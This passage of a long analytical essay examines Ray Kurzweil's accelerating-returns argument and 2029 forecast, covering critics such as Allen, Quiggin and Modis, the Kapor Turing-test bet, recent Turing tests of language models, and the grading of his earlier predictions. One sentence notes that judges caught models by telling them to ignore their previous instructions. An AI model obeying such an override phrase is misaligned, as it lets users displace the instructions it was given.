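Their main objection was what they called the complexity brake. The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011) quotes them as writing that understanding the brain's structure is "getting harder as we learn more", because each closer look reveals more variation. Progress in neuroscience is also irregular. Their examples include the discovery that the brain can reorganise itself, which nobody could have predicted from a growth curve.

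Kurzweil's equations assume that doubling computing power doubles the amount of new knowledge produced per year. If discoveries instead get harder, so that new knowledge per year grows only with the square root of computing power, the model with constant resources gives growth in proportion to the square of time, which is slower than exponential. With exponentially growing resources, it gives ordinary exponential growth, in which the growth rate doesn't rise. Whether returns accelerate in the model therefore depends on how quickly research is assumed to get harder, and Kurzweil's chart provides evidence about this only for computer hardware.

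Kurzweil replied within weeks in *Kurzweil Responds* (2011), complaining that Allen had cited only the 2001 essay and had not addressed the arguments in the book. On the brain's complexity, he argued that its inherited design has to fit into the genome, which he puts at about 50 million bytes after compression, with roughly half of that concerning the brain. He concluded that much of the brain must consist of repeated patterns, and said that engineers already manage larger software systems.

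This is a good reply to the claim that every brain circuit has its own design, but a weaker reply to the brake, because a short set of instructions can still take a very long time to understand. The genome also leaves out whatever a brain learns during its life.

Neither side supplied the numbers needed to settle the dispute. AI Impacts commented that Allen's claims are too qualitative to show that progress will be too slow to meet a particular date, and that better measures of progress in brain science and AI would help. Some critics disputed the date but accepted that superintelligent AI could eventually arrive. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist, grants in *The Singularity Is Far* that people may have built superintelligent AIs a century from now, but thinks this is less likely than enthusiasts suppose.

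Since 2011, the third route, building from scratch, has gone much better than Allen and Greaves expected. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel as saying that models could not reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023 but by 2026 had solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, a famous set of open questions in mathematics. That progress did not require the understanding of the brain that Allen and Greaves thought was far off.

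Whether rising difficulty slows progress is still in dispute, now for AI research. According to Noahpinion, the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas find that AI progress has sped up but that each unit of it costs more than the last, and they conclude that new ideas are probably getting harder to find. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, however, guesses that AI itself accounts for perhaps 80% of the recent acceleration at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models. Both can be true, because AI tools can speed up research even as it gets harder. Kurzweil's bend appears only if the tools improve faster than the difficulty grows.

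### Tuomi and the choice of data

In *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law* (2002), the Finnish technology researcher Ilkka Tuomi questioned the computing record. He argued that people had stretched Moore's law into several different claims and that the common versions did not match the industry's history. Kurzweil replied in 2003 that the improvement in computing was far too large for such disputes to explain away.

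He often illustrates this with the IBM 7094 from his student days at MIT, which filled half a building and cost tens of millions of dollars. In his interview with the Computer History Museum, he said the computer in a mobile phone was a million times cheaper and a thousand times more powerful than the 7094, a billionfold gain in computing per dollar, and that "we'll do it again in the next 25 years".

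A comparison like this is enough to rebut the claim that computing hasn't grown roughly exponentially. Even if the cost or speed of the IBM machine were off by a factor of a hundred, the improvement would still be ten millionfold. But two data points give only an average rate, so they can't show acceleration. The first billionfold gain took about forty years, or 16 months per doubling. The next would have to come at 10 months per doubling. Evidence for that acceleration has to come from the machines in between, and criticism like Tuomi's casts doubt on their figures.

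The choice of machines could also affect the bend in the curve. A computer may become famous because it was unusually fast or cheap for its time. If that was equally true in every decade, the selection raises the whole curve without changing its shape. But if the early machines are famous merely for being early and the later ones for their performance, the selection produces part of the acceleration.

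A broader version of the charge is that Kurzweil picks technologies that happen to be improving quickly. His essay claims that the law applies to all technology, but his measured examples are information technologies, broadly defined: memory, communications, the internet and DNA sequencing. The Australian economist John Quiggin (2005), in *Singularity draft review*, argued that outside computing and communications the pace of change had "slowed to a crawl". He wrote that Americans spent more time in their cars than a generation earlier, often moving more slowly, and that no recent biotechnology had affected society as much as penicillin or the contraceptive pill. Quiggin says that believers in the Singularity tend to brush such cases aside. They reply with a forecast about another technology, that slow cars won't matter once people can upload their minds and travel at the speed of light.

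### Quiggin's economic argument

Quiggin saw no sign in 2005 that the computing trend was slowing, and he asked what a thousandfold improvement over twenty years would do to the economy. Computers might do mostly the same things as before at almost no cost, and would then soon stop adding to growth. Or digital methods might take over one industry after another, as they had in photography and music, and those industries would start to improve as fast as computing.

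The outcome depends on the elasticity of demand for computation, meaning the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by one percent. Total spending is proportional to p^(1−ε), where p is the price and ε is the elasticity. If the price halves ten times, spending rises 32-fold with an elasticity of 1.5 and falls to a thirty-second of its original level with an elasticity of 0.5. Computing keeps a steady share of the economy, as it roughly had for decades, only if the elasticity is very close to 1, a balance economists call a knife-edge. Quiggin thought the actual value was "a bit greater than one, but not a lot".

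Kurzweil's calculation assumes something similar. Between 2005 and the early 2030s, the price of computing falls by a factor of about two million, while spending rises tenfold. The starting price here comes from the fitted curve and the final price from the book's text. If the lower price caused all the extra spending, the elasticity would be about 1.16. So the two men disagree about what computing will do, but not necessarily about how much of it the world will buy.

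Quiggin is doubtful because many problems may resemble weather forecasting, where steady improvements require exponentially more computation. (He called these problems "polynomial" in complexity, but commenters pointed out that he meant exponential.) Each thousandfold increase in computing then brings the same improvement as the last. The computing power that Kurzweil counts in brains would grow a billionfold while forecasts improved at a steady pace.

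Tyler Emerson, who defended Kurzweil in the comments, replied that a hundred years of data put the burden of proof on the sceptics. He cited the physicist Seth Lloyd's calculation that one kilogram of matter could in principle perform about 10⁵⁰ operations per second. Another commenter asked why anyone should expect the trend to last another thirty years if it has to end at some point. Emerson's physical limit is a fair answer to the claim that computing must soon stop improving, but it doesn't address elasticity or what the computing achieves. He also conceded that trend data are much more useful qualitatively than for predicting when the Singularity might come.

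American growth figures have so far looked more like Quiggin's first case. The Foundation for American Innovation's *kurzweilomics revisited* found no acceleration in real growth from 2002 to 2024. Growth exceeded 3.5% only in 2004, at the start of the housing bubble, and in 2021, during the recovery from the pandemic. Kurzweil acknowledged a "productivity puzzle" in his 2024 book, *The Singularity Is Nearer*. These figures count against his expectation that faster technological progress would bring faster economic growth, but they all predate 2029 and 2045.

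*The Singularity has been postponed* (Quiggin, 2026) republished the review in October 2026 with the subtitle "Like fusion power, superhuman AI is 20 years away". The elasticity argument concerns what cheap computing does to the economy, so it doesn't support that or any other estimate of when a machine will match a person. Quiggin's preface to a second reissue in November, *The singularity and the knife-edge* (2026), is more careful. The price of AI output is falling fast and demand is rising fast, and he asks whether demand will rise enough to pay for the new data centres. If superintelligent agents are built, AI could take over the economy. If AI transforms only some fields, such as programming and mathematics, investors will lose most of the money they have put into the largest data centres. He finds the second outcome "a bit more plausible" but adds that no one can tell for sure.

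## How the 2029 forecast has fared so far

Kurzweil has kept the 2029 date since 1999, though he has changed his estimate of the brain's computing power, his hardware prices and his description of human-level AI. It is too early to call the forecast right or wrong, but recent Turing tests give some idea of how close machines are to the standard he set, and his predictions for 2009 and 2019 show how reliable his other dates have been.

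### The same date since 1999

Ray Kurzweil recalls, in remarks collected on the web page *Ray Kurzweil*, that Stanford University organised a conference in 2000 in response to his forecast. He says about 80% of the several hundred AI experts there agreed that machines would reach human-level intelligence, but thought it would take a hundred years. He repeated the 2029 date in his 2005 book. *The Singularity Is Nearer*, published in June 2024, keeps both 2029 and 2045, according to Mediafax's *„Profetul” singularității*.

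Kurzweil has not changed his forecast in 2026 either. TeamDay's *Ray Kurzweil 2029 AGI Prediction* quotes him as saying "I still predict 2029" on the podcast Moonshots. Elon Musk had predicted 2026, and Kurzweil replied that people would not be convinced that early. On 24 September, itmania.hu's *2045-re milliószorosára nőhet az emberi intelligencia egy neves jövőkutató szerint* reported that he still expected human-level AI around 2029.

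The reasoning behind the date has been less stable. On Science Friday, Kurzweil said he had estimated that matching a human would take "about a trillion calculations per second" and that computers would reach that speed in 2029. His 2005 figure for one brain was ten thousand times higher. He may have meant a trillion per dollar, since his chart counts calculations per dollar. In that case, $1,000 would buy 10¹⁵ calculations per second, still a tenth of the 2005 figure. The lower threshold happens to offset some of the delay in hardware.

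Kurzweil's description of the goal has also changed. In 1999 he predicted a machine that could do anything a human can. In January 2026 he described artificial general intelligence (AGI), his current term for human-level AI, as expertise in thousands of fields combined with the ability to connect insights across them. No person has that combination, so a machine could match an ordinary person in 2029 and still fall short of this description. The written test Kurzweil once agreed to is therefore useful for judging the forecast.

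### The bet with Mitchell Kapor

In Kapor and Kurzweil (2002), *Bet 1*, the computing pioneer Mitchell Kapor bet Kurzweil that no machine would have passed the Turing test by 2029. The $20,000 stake goes to the Electronic Frontier Foundation if Kapor wins and to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil wins. The Long Now Foundation administers the bet.

Kurzweil (2002), in *A wager on the Turing test*, set out the rules. Each man, or someone he chooses, sits on a three-person committee, and the two of them agree on the third member. The committee appoints three judges and three human "foils" whom the judges don't know. Each judge then interviews the computer and all three foils by text message, for two hours each, which makes 24 hours of interviews in total. The computer and the foils may invent their life stories. To pass, the computer must meet two conditions:

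- At least two of the three judges decide that it is human.
- Each judge ranks the four candidates from least to most human, and the computer's median rank is at least as high as that of two of the foils.

These conditions are demanding even for a perfect imitation. Suppose the judges can't tell the candidates apart, and each labels one of the four at random as the machine. The computer then meets the first condition with a probability of

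3 × (3/4)² × (1/4) + (3/4)³ ≈ 84%

To meet the second condition, the computer has to finish in the top two of four, with ties counted in its favour, so it could fail nearly half the time. A session includes at least three such trials, but the general rules don't specify how many the computer has to pass. The committee's decision on this could settle a close contest.

Another problem is finding eligible humans. The rules exclude anyone whose intelligence has been enhanced by machine intelligence, even through an external computer. Read strictly, this could rule out people who regularly think with the help of a chatbot, and by 2029 there may be few people who don't.

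### Turing tests of language models

*Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) describes the best-known recent experiments, the first of which became public in 2025. A judge exchanged messages with a person and a language model at the same time for up to five minutes, then chose which one seemed human. Judges who can't tell the difference will choose the machine half the time.

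Across 1,023 games, students and paid online participants chose OpenAI's GPT-4.5 over the real person 73% of the time, and Meta's LLaMa-3.1 56% of the time. ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, won 23% of its games, so the judges were not just guessing. Both language models had instructions to play an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. With minimal instructions, GPT-4.5 won 36% of its games and LLaMa-3.1 won 38%. The bet would allow such a role because it lets candidates invent their histories.

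Jones and Bergen then repeated the test with 205 new online participants and a fixed length of 15 minutes. Judges chose GPT-5 as the human in 59% of its games and LLaMa in 56%. Online participants had chosen LLaMa 65% of the time in the shorter games. The extra minutes may have helped the judges, but a drop of that size could also be chance.

Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, tested ChatGPT 5.2 in Finnish in games lasting 30 to 100 minutes. They expected the model to do worse than in English because it had probably trained on much less Finnish. At the end, 17 of the 36 judges identified the human, 16 mistook the machine for the human and 3 were undecided. Of the 23 assessments that treated colloquial Finnish as a sign of a person, only 2 were correct and 15 were wrong.

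| | The bet | Jones and Bergen, first games | Jones and Bergen, longer games | Segersven and Henttonen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 2 hours per candidate | Up to 5 minutes for both | 15 minutes for both | 30 to 100 minutes |
| Judges | Three, chosen by the committee | Students and online participants | Online participants | Volunteers from a university database |
| Humans per machine | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
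| Result | Due by the end of 2029 | GPT-4.5 won 73% | GPT-5 won 59% | Judges were right 47% of the time |

None of these experiments comes close to the conditions of the bet. Judges in the 15-minute games had an average of seven and a half minutes for each candidate, a sixteenth of what the bet allows. The Finnish games lasted much longer, but the judges asked only about five questions each and also had to answer another player's questions. The sample of 36 final verdicts is also too small to rule out that such judges do noticeably better than chance.

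The committee can also pick judges who know what to try. In the five-minute games, judges were most accurate when they typed something strange or used known tricks for derailing language models, such as telling them to ignore their previous instructions. Few judges did so, but a skilled judge with two hours could try dozens of these tricks. Developers, however, have until the end of 2029 to make their systems resistant to them.

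Machines do worse in speech. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), human judges correctly classified about 84% of spoken dialogues between a person and a machine. Imitating a particular person is also harder than imitating people in general. *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) tested a system that impersonated one of the paper's authors, using ten years of the author's messages. Friends and colleagues picked the real author in 13 of 20 rounds, too few to tell whether they did better than chance. The bet requires neither skill, because the interviews are in text and the judges don't know the foils.

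Kurzweil expected disputes about what counts as a pass. When a chatbot named Eugene Goostman supposedly passed a Turing test in 2014, he posted a transcript to show the chatbot's weaknesses. According to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), he foresaw a long period of dubious claims. A commenter on *Large language models pass the Turing test*, an Effective Altruism Forum post about the GPT-4.5 result, also thought it too early to say AI had passed.

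Forecasters still favour Kurzweil. Barnett (2020) asked users of the forecasting site Metaculus *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, and they gave a probability of 85% in October 2025. On the prediction market Manifold, *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?* stood at 60% in July 2025. The Manifold market pays out only if the Long Now Foundation announces that Kurzweil has won, which may explain part of the difference.

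Winning the bet would still not show that a machine matches people across intellectual tasks. Judges made small talk in 61% of the five-minute games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. Some of their most accurate verdicts came from noticing that a candidate didn't know something, so a machine can lose by knowing too much. Jones and Bergen suggest that the test measures how humanlike a system seems, which is not the same as intelligence. Longer interviews by better judges would test more abilities, but Kurzweil could still win the bet and be wrong about human-level AI, or lose it and be right.

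Some newspapers have been less careful. In May, Ta Nea's *Τι μορφή θα έχει η AI το 2029;* (2026) told Greek readers that the prediction seemed to be coming true with mathematical precision. The article also described the law of accelerating returns as a doubling of technological power every two decades. At that rate, computers would be only about two and a half times as powerful now as in 1999.

### His record on earlier dates

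Kurzweil often cites his past accuracy to support his 2029 prediction. His first count, from January 2010, appears in *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism*, a critical IEEE Spectrum article by the science journalist John Rennie. Kurzweil judged 89 of the 108 predictions in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* entirely correct by the end of 2009 and another 13 "essentially correct", meaning they would come true within a few years. Together, the two groups gave him a score of 94.4%.

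Kurzweil later used a longer list, saying on a TWiT podcast that 86% of his 147 predictions were accurate, or about 127. Others repeat this figure as if it were an independent finding. Peter Diamandis, who founded Singularity University with him, titled a newsletter article *Ray Kurzweil, The Man Who Predicted the Future*.

Independent graders have been much harsher. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, split the 1999 book's predictions for 2009 into 172 statements. In *Assessing Kurzweil*, nine volunteers graded them, each taking them in a different random order. Armstrong later repeated this for the predictions for 2019, with 105 statements and 34 volunteers.

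| Grader | What they graded | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, January 2010 | 108 predictions for 2009 | 94% | 6%, including 3 partly correct |
| Kurzweil, later count | 147 predictions | 86% | 14%, including any partly correct |
| Armstrong's volunteers | 172 statements about 2009 | about half | about half |
| Armstrong's volunteers | 105 statements about 2019 | 24% | 67% |

The 2019 percentages come from Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* and combine strong and weak verdicts. The volunteers graded 12% of the predictions true, 12% weakly true, 15% weakly false and 52% false, and could not decide on 10%.

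Armstrong considered the 2009 result pretty good for ten-year predictions, though in his *Call for volunteers* for the second round he described it as much worse than Kurzweil's own evaluation. That seems fair, because specific predictions about technology ten years ahead can go wrong in many ways, and getting half of them right takes some knowledge.

The results for 2019 are harder to defend. *Assessing Kurzweil predictions about 2019* (2020) calls them "considerably worse", with more than half strongly wrong. Some of the failures stem from Kurzweil's expectation that virtual reality would become part of everyday life. He predicted phone calls with three-dimensional images realistic enough to make people think the caller was in the room, and artificial touch that was widely available and fully convincing. One mistaken expectation could therefore make several predictions wrong, so the percentage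 makes his record look worse than a count of separate mistakes would.

That excuse doesn't cover his hardware forecast. *Kurzweil's bad predictions about 2019* (2019), a personal blog post, puts the computing power of an expensive Apple desktop at about a thousandth of what he had predicted. This miss matters more to the 2029 date than the failures in virtual reality, because cheap hardware was the part of his argument he had measured best.

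Kurzweil's success rate fell from about half for forecasts ten years out to a quarter for those twenty years out, and 2029 was thirty years away when he first named it. Two results from different groups of volunteers are too few to extrapolate from, but they don't support the idea that a good score on shorter forecasts carries over to the longest one.

### How the wording changes the score

Kurzweil and the volunteers graded many of the same predictions, so most of the gap must come from how each interpreted the wording. In 2005 Kurzweil told an audience that "By 2010 computers will disappear", because they would be small enough to build into clothing. Taken literally, the prediction was false. Rennie points out in IEEE Spectrum that the looser reading, in which phones and other small devices replace desktop computers, was already coming true when Kurzweil spoke.

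Many of the predictions also combine a safe claim with a risky one. For 2009, Kurzweil wrote that portable computers would be much lighter and thinner, that personal computers would come in many shapes and sizes, and that they would commonly be embedded in clothing and jewellery. If a grader accepted the first two claims and rejected the third, Kurzweil would score 67% with the claims counted as three predictions. If they were counted as one, a strict grader would give him no credit and a generous one would mark the whole prediction essentially correct. The total number of predictions depends on how the claims are divided, and has been put at 108, 147 and 172.

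Words like "common" are even more open to interpretation. Kurzweil defended his prediction about displays in eyeglasses by saying he had never claimed they would be the majority, "or even common". He counted his prediction about telephone translation as correct because smartphone apps for it had appeared at the end of 2009. He also wrote that many if not most chips were already three-dimensional. Rennie cites a 2008 market survey with a forecast that such chips would reach only about 25% of the memory market and 6% of the rest by 2015.

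A comment on *Assessing Kurzweil* explains that the scores differ so much because charitable readers tend to find a vague prediction basically true, while stricter readers don't. The forecaster is likely to be the most charitable reader, since he remembers what he meant. Robertson reports in *Ray Kurzweil’s predictions for 2009 were ‘unarguably accurate,’ he says* that Kurzweil insisted his 2009 predictions were accurate when the Forbes writer Alex Knapp criticised them.

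Strict grading can also be unfair. A volunteer may misunderstand a prediction, and since most random statements about the future are false, misunderstandings will usually lower the score. Kurzweil expected self-driving cars by 2009. He was right that they would come, and they now carry passengers in San Francisco, but anyone who had started a business relying on his date would have gone bankrupt before they arrived. The stricter standard is appropriate for a forecast that only predicts a year.

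A correct prediction also doesn't always show foresight. Admirers credit Kurzweil with predicting in 1990 that people would use networked computers for information and commerce, but by 1987 the French were already using almost three million terminals on the Minitel network to look up phone numbers and chat with strangers. None of these gradings compares his score with that of a well-informed person who simply expected existing products to spread, as a fair test would.

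The 2029 bet avoids most of these problems because it has a deadline, stated conditions, and judges who are neither Kurzweil nor his critics. Kurzweil deserves credit for agreeing to it.

### What a correct date would prove

If a machine wins the bet in 2029 and also matches people across intellectual tasks, Kurzweil's date would be right. But the software would probably have come from expensive training on text rather than from reverse-engineering the brain, the route he relied on most.

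Kurzweil's defenders can say that he identified what would drive AI progress and that the route it took matters less. TechRadar's *Ray Kurzweil’s 1991 AI predictions feel strikingly familiar today* describes an interview in which he expected a "gradual price/performance revolution" to make it practical to process all kinds of information digitally. He also estimated that 80% to 90% of the brain works on pattern recognition and learning skills. The article argues that today's models became useful largely because scale, computing power and costs all finally reached workable levels.

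Rough arithmetic supports them. An ordinary personal computer in 1999 ran about 10⁸ instructions per second, while $1,000 of graphics hardware in 2020 could perform about 10¹³ operations per second. A training run that cost $100 million in 2020 would have cost around $10 trillion at 1999 hardware prices, roughly the annual output of the American economy. Even with all the right ideas, researchers in 1999 could not have used them. Kurzweil saw this dependence on cheap hardware earlier than most people, and he didn't need to know which program would run on it.

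But knowing what drives AI progress isn't enough to predict the year. Hardware fell behind Kurzweil's fitted curve, while developers spent far more than the $1,000 on which he based his projections. If human-level AI arrives in 2029, it may be because the hardware shortfall and unexpectedly large budgets happened to offset each other.

If Kurzweil's forecast turns out to be close, how much of that we should attribute to luck depends on how we came to notice him. A forecaster who picks a year at random from a century has about a 7% chance of landing within three years of the event. If twenty people do this independently, there is about a 77% chance that at least one succeeds, and journalists will find that person afterwards. Kurzweil was already famous for this date in 1999 and bet money on it in 2002, so his success would deserve more credit than a correct forecast found in an old magazine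 after the event.

Even so, we can't tell from one success which part of his reasoning worked, and his earlier predictions are more useful for that. If his method could date inventions to within a few years, his predictions of hardware prices for 2020 and technologies for 2019 should have been roughly right, but most were not. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, treated Kurzweil's 1999 predictions as one of five case studies in how to judge and improve such forecasts. Judged by those predictions, his method is good at showing which technologies will become affordable but poor at predicting when people will use them.

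### What the critics got wrong

In 2010, Rennie wrote in IEEE Spectrum that neuroscientists and AI researchers thought the timeline highly unrealistic, because nobody had more than a faint idea how to reverse-engineer a brain or build a machine that could pass as human. They were right about the brain, but they wrongly assumed, as Kurzweil largely did, that understanding it was a necessary step.

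The experts at the Stanford conference made a bolder claim by putting human-level AI a hundred years away, if Kurzweil remembers it correctly. Not knowing how to build it is a reason to spread the probability over many decades, including the early ones. It no more justifies picking 2100 than a price curve justifies picking 2029. A critic who in 2000 gave human-level AI by 2029 a 10% chance would have made a reasonable forecast even if it arrived on time. One who called the date absurd, and so put the chance close to zero, was as overconfident as Kurzweil, even if 2029 passes without it.

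## Brooks's music-player forecast and how exponential trends end

In November 2004, thirteen years before he warned against exponentialism, Brooks extended some exponential trends himself in his article *The Other Exponentials*. We can now check two of its forecasts. Both were far off, one because the trend stalled and the other because it sped up.

### The iPod and the genome

A $400 iPod, Apple's portable music player, held 10 gigabytes in 2003 and 20 by early 2004. Brooks wrote in MIT Technology Review that if capacity kept doubling every year, people would carry 20 petabytes, or 20 million gigabytes, in their pockets in 20 years. He expected that an iPod might hold 20 million books by 2014, and that by 2024 a teenager could "probably" carry every movie ever made.

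| Year | Capacity if it doubled every year | Actual device | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 | 10 GB | 10 GB iPod | none |
| 2007 | 160 GB | 160 GB iPod | none |
| 2017 | 160,000 GB | 256 GB iPhone | 640-fold |
| 2024 | 20 million GB | 1,000 GB iPhone | about 20,000-fold |

The forecast was exactly right for three years. Brooks used the iPod example as a warning in his 2017 essay, and Inverse's retelling gives 160 gigabytes for 2007 and 256 for the best iPhones ten years later. This comparison understates the forecast's error, because those iPhones cost far more than $400. Apple's last iPod at about that price, sold until 2022, also held 256 gigabytes, fewer than four doublings above the 2004 model.

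Inverse links the stall to flash memory and weak consumer demand. Flash replaced the tiny hard disks of the early iPods and cost more per gigabyte. Demand weakened because people began to stream music and films instead of storing them. Brooks had also predicted "always-connected broadband lives" in the same article, and that trend removed much of the reason for players' storage to keep growing.

His second forecast was about DNA. Reading one base pair, a single letter of the genetic code, cost $10 in 1990, and he reported that it was expected to cost a cent in 2005. That is a thousandfold fall in 15 years, or a halving every 18 months. Another thousandfold fall by 2020 would cut the price of reading a whole human genome, which has 3.2 billion base pairs, from $32 million to $32,000.

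The National Human Genome Research Institute, the American agency that tracks these costs, put the actual figure for 2020 below $1,000. The price had halved about once a year from $32 million in 2005. It fell fastest after 2007, when laboratories switched to machines that read millions of DNA fragments at once.

Brooks used the same method for both forecasts, but the genome trend had run for about ten halvings and the iPod trend for only one doubling. Unlike many forecasters, he attached a condition to the storage forecast ("if this annual doubling holds up"), but he replaced it with "probably" when he predicted a teenager with every movie ever made.

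### Why Moore's law slowed

The iPod's storage stopped growing largely because buyers had enough, while chips ran into physical limits. In *The End of Moore's Law*, Brooks explains that a part of a digital circuit only has to tell yes from no, and he compares the signal to a pile of sand on a table. Half as much sand still makes a pile, so engineers could keep halving the signal. Batteries can't be shrunk the same way, because storing a given amount of energy takes a certain number of atoms.

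Chip components lie on a flat surface, so to fit twice as many into the same area, engineers have to shrink each one to 71% of its former length and width. After 25 doublings, the chip holds 33 million times as many components, each about 5,800 times narrower. Brooks compares this shrinking to repeatedly halving a pile of sand, which has to stop at a single grain.

Heat became a problem earlier. In 1974 Robert Dennard and his colleagues at IBM worked out how to shrink transistors while keeping the power used per square millimetre constant. Their method, called Dennard scaling, let engineers make each generation of chips faster without overheating. Clock speed, the number of steps a processor takes per second, rose from about 5 million in 1981 to 2 billion in 2000. But very small transistors leak current, and the extra heat ended Dennard scaling. Clock speeds levelled off at about 3.5 billion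 steps per second.

Kurzweil's 2005 book projected that clock speed would rise exponentially until 2016. Rieber, in *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology*, notes that actual speeds fell well short of this, and gives similar examples from computer memory. Makers of DRAM, the working memory of most computers, had quadrupled chip capacity every three years for two decades, but between 2006 and 2010 they doubled it only once. The price of hard-disk storage fell exponentially for about 30 years until October 2011, when floods in Thailand destroyed several factories. Prices rose for a while and then stayed fairly flat. Computation per dollar, the measure Kurzweil relies on most, was still improving exponentially in Rieber's data.

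Chipmakers responded to the heat problem by putting several processors on one chip. In 2004, Brooks listed Intel's plan for a second processor among his "other exponentials", although Intel needed it partly because an older exponential had just ended. Extra processors help only with work that can be divided among them. If a tenth of a program has to run in sequence, even a million processors can't make it more than ten times faster.

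The third limit is cost. Brooks puts the price of a chip factory at about $7 billion. *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2011) quotes an estimate that this price doubles every three years, or grows about tenfold each decade. The industry can afford that only if its sales grow at a similar pace or fewer companies build factories.

### How computing for AI kept growing

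Despite this, AI did not soon run short of computing power. Training a neural network mostly means repeating the same simple arithmetic on enormous amounts of data, so the work can easily be split among many processors. Graphics chips, which companies developed for video games, are built for this kind of work. Brooks calls them the "one glaring exception" to the conventional computer design that Moore's law had kept in place.

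AI developers bought these chips in growing numbers, added others designed specifically for neural networks, and connected thousands of them into clusters. In 2024 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, estimated that the computation used to train leading models had grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. That means doubling every five to six months, compared with every two years for Moore's law.

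Growth this fast requires rapidly growing budgets. If training computation grows fourfold a year while the price of computing halves every two years, a developer's spending has to rise eightfold every two years to buy 16 times as much computation at half the price. A training run that costs $100 million at the start would cost $800 million after two years and about $3.3 trillion after ten, roughly a tenth of annual US economic output. A further tenfold saving from cheaper chips or more efficient designs would delay that level of spending by little more than two years.

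Growth in computation is limited by more than money. In a 2024 analysis, Epoch AI identified electric power and chip supply as the tightest constraints, and judged that developers could probably keep up the pace until 2030. Once budgets stop growing, computation could still grow, but only as fast as the hardware improves. On the assumptions above, the doubling time would lengthen from six months to two years, so a system ten doublings away would arrive in 20 years instead of five. A forecaster who extrapolates recent growth in AI computation therefore also needs to forecast how long investors will pay for it.

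### Modis and the missing ceiling

A change from faster processors to many parallel ones fits Kurzweil's theory, since he expects one S-curve to take over as another flattens. Theodore Modis, a physicist and business forecaster who collected some of the historical data in Kurzweil's 2005 book, thinks the whole series will flatten too.

Modis (2012), in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, argues that natural growth follows an S-curve because it depends both on how much has already grown and on how much room is left. He calculates that an S-curve differs from an exponential by 15% once it has reached 13% of its ceiling. From there, it can grow only about sevenfold, or fewer than three doublings, whereas Kurzweil's Singularity requires a billionfold increase.

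This calculation is correct, but Modis also has to show that computing is already near the 13% point. He argues that a process below about a tenth of its ceiling can't yet have a serious impact on society, just as a tree seedling is still small enough for rabbits to eat. But we know roughly how tall a tree will grow, and we don't know the ceiling for computing. Computers had already transformed banking and science by the 1980s, so by Modis's rule their ceiling should have been no more than about ten times their level then. By 2012, they were thousands of times more powerful than they had been in the 1980s.

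He applied the argument to Moore's law and expected the number of transistors on a chip to grow less than eightfold before levelling off in the late 2020s. The newest Intel processor on his chart had about 3 billion. Nvidia's Blackwell, an AI chip announced in 2024, has 208 billion on two joined pieces of silicon. Each piece has more than 30 times as many transistors as the Intel processor.

Modis answers Kurzweil's series of S-curves by arguing that the small curves fit inside a larger one, and that each lasts less time as the larger one nears its ceiling. His example is Microsoft Windows. Windows XP went longer without a successor than any earlier version, while Vista lasted 57% as long and Windows 7 about 53%. He inferred that the technology was more than two-thirds exhausted. But Windows 10 then went six years without a successor, longer than XP.

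Modis's forecast for the internet also set the ceiling too low. In 2005 he fitted an S-curve to the number of American users and concluded that it would level off at 72% of the population. Fisher and Severini (2025) report in *Making AI Inevitable* that the share is now around 92% and still rising, though they say Modis had presented his figure as notional rather than strictly scientific. Still, internet use was easier to forecast than computing power, because a share of the population can't exceed 100%.

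An S-curve fitted to early data can sometimes predict where growth will stop. Using data up to 1988, Modis predicted that deaths from AIDS would level off at about 2.3% of all American deaths in the 1990s, while other forecasters expected a catastrophe. The later figures fitted his curve until new medicines brought the deaths down. But we still need a way to recognise in advance the cases where such a forecast will work.

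### Two ceilings, one set of early data

Suppose a quantity starts at 1 and initially doubles every year. One forecaster thinks its ceiling is 1,000 and another thinks it is a million. The S-curve formula gives these values:

| Year | Ceiling of 1,000 | Ceiling of 1,000,000 | Pure exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 7.9 | 8.0 | 8 |
| 5 | 31 | 32 | 32 |
| 7 | 114 | 128 | 128 |
| 10 | 506 | 1,023 | 1,024 |
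| 15 | 970 | 31,728 | 32,768 |
| 20 | 999 | 511,856 | 1,048,576 |

After five years, the two S-curves differ by only 3%, although one ceiling is a thousand times higher than the other. If the measurements are accurate to within 10%, the forecasters can't tell who is right until about the seventh year. Three years later, the lower curve is halfway to its ceiling. If the event they are forecasting requires a level of 10,000, the higher curve reaches it in the fourteenth year, but the lower curve never does.

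Modis found the same problem in his own work. His S-curve for world population in the twentieth century levels off at around ten billion. When he fitted one to the population since the time of Christ, he got a ceiling of 1.75 trillion, to be reached by the year 2700. He acknowledges an uncertainty of up to 75% either way in ceilings estimated from early data. But changing which centuries he included changed the ceiling by a factor of more than a hundred, which is well outside that range.

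In *Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?*, Jin, Ni and colleagues (2025) fitted a sum of S-curves to counts of famous AI systems and research papers, with one curve for each wave of enthusiasm since the 1950s. They conclude that the present wave was growing fastest around 2024 and will fade between 2035 and 2040 unless there is a fundamental breakthrough. Their data end in 2023, so the turning point lies just beyond the last measurement. The counts can also level off while AI systems keep improving, because a single new system may be worth more than a hundred old ones.

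### Were the trends exponential to begin with?

Modis thinks Kurzweil's curves will bend downwards. Nagy and colleagues tested long records of information technology for exponential growth and found that the growth had been faster than exponential.

They used six measures: the amount of data that fits into a given volume, the speed of data transmission, the speed of calculation, and the cost of each. Five of the six series go back to the nineteenth century. To avoid having to track every machine, they kept only those that set a new record. They then fitted a family of curves

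y(t) = (1 + λ(α + βt))^(1/λ)

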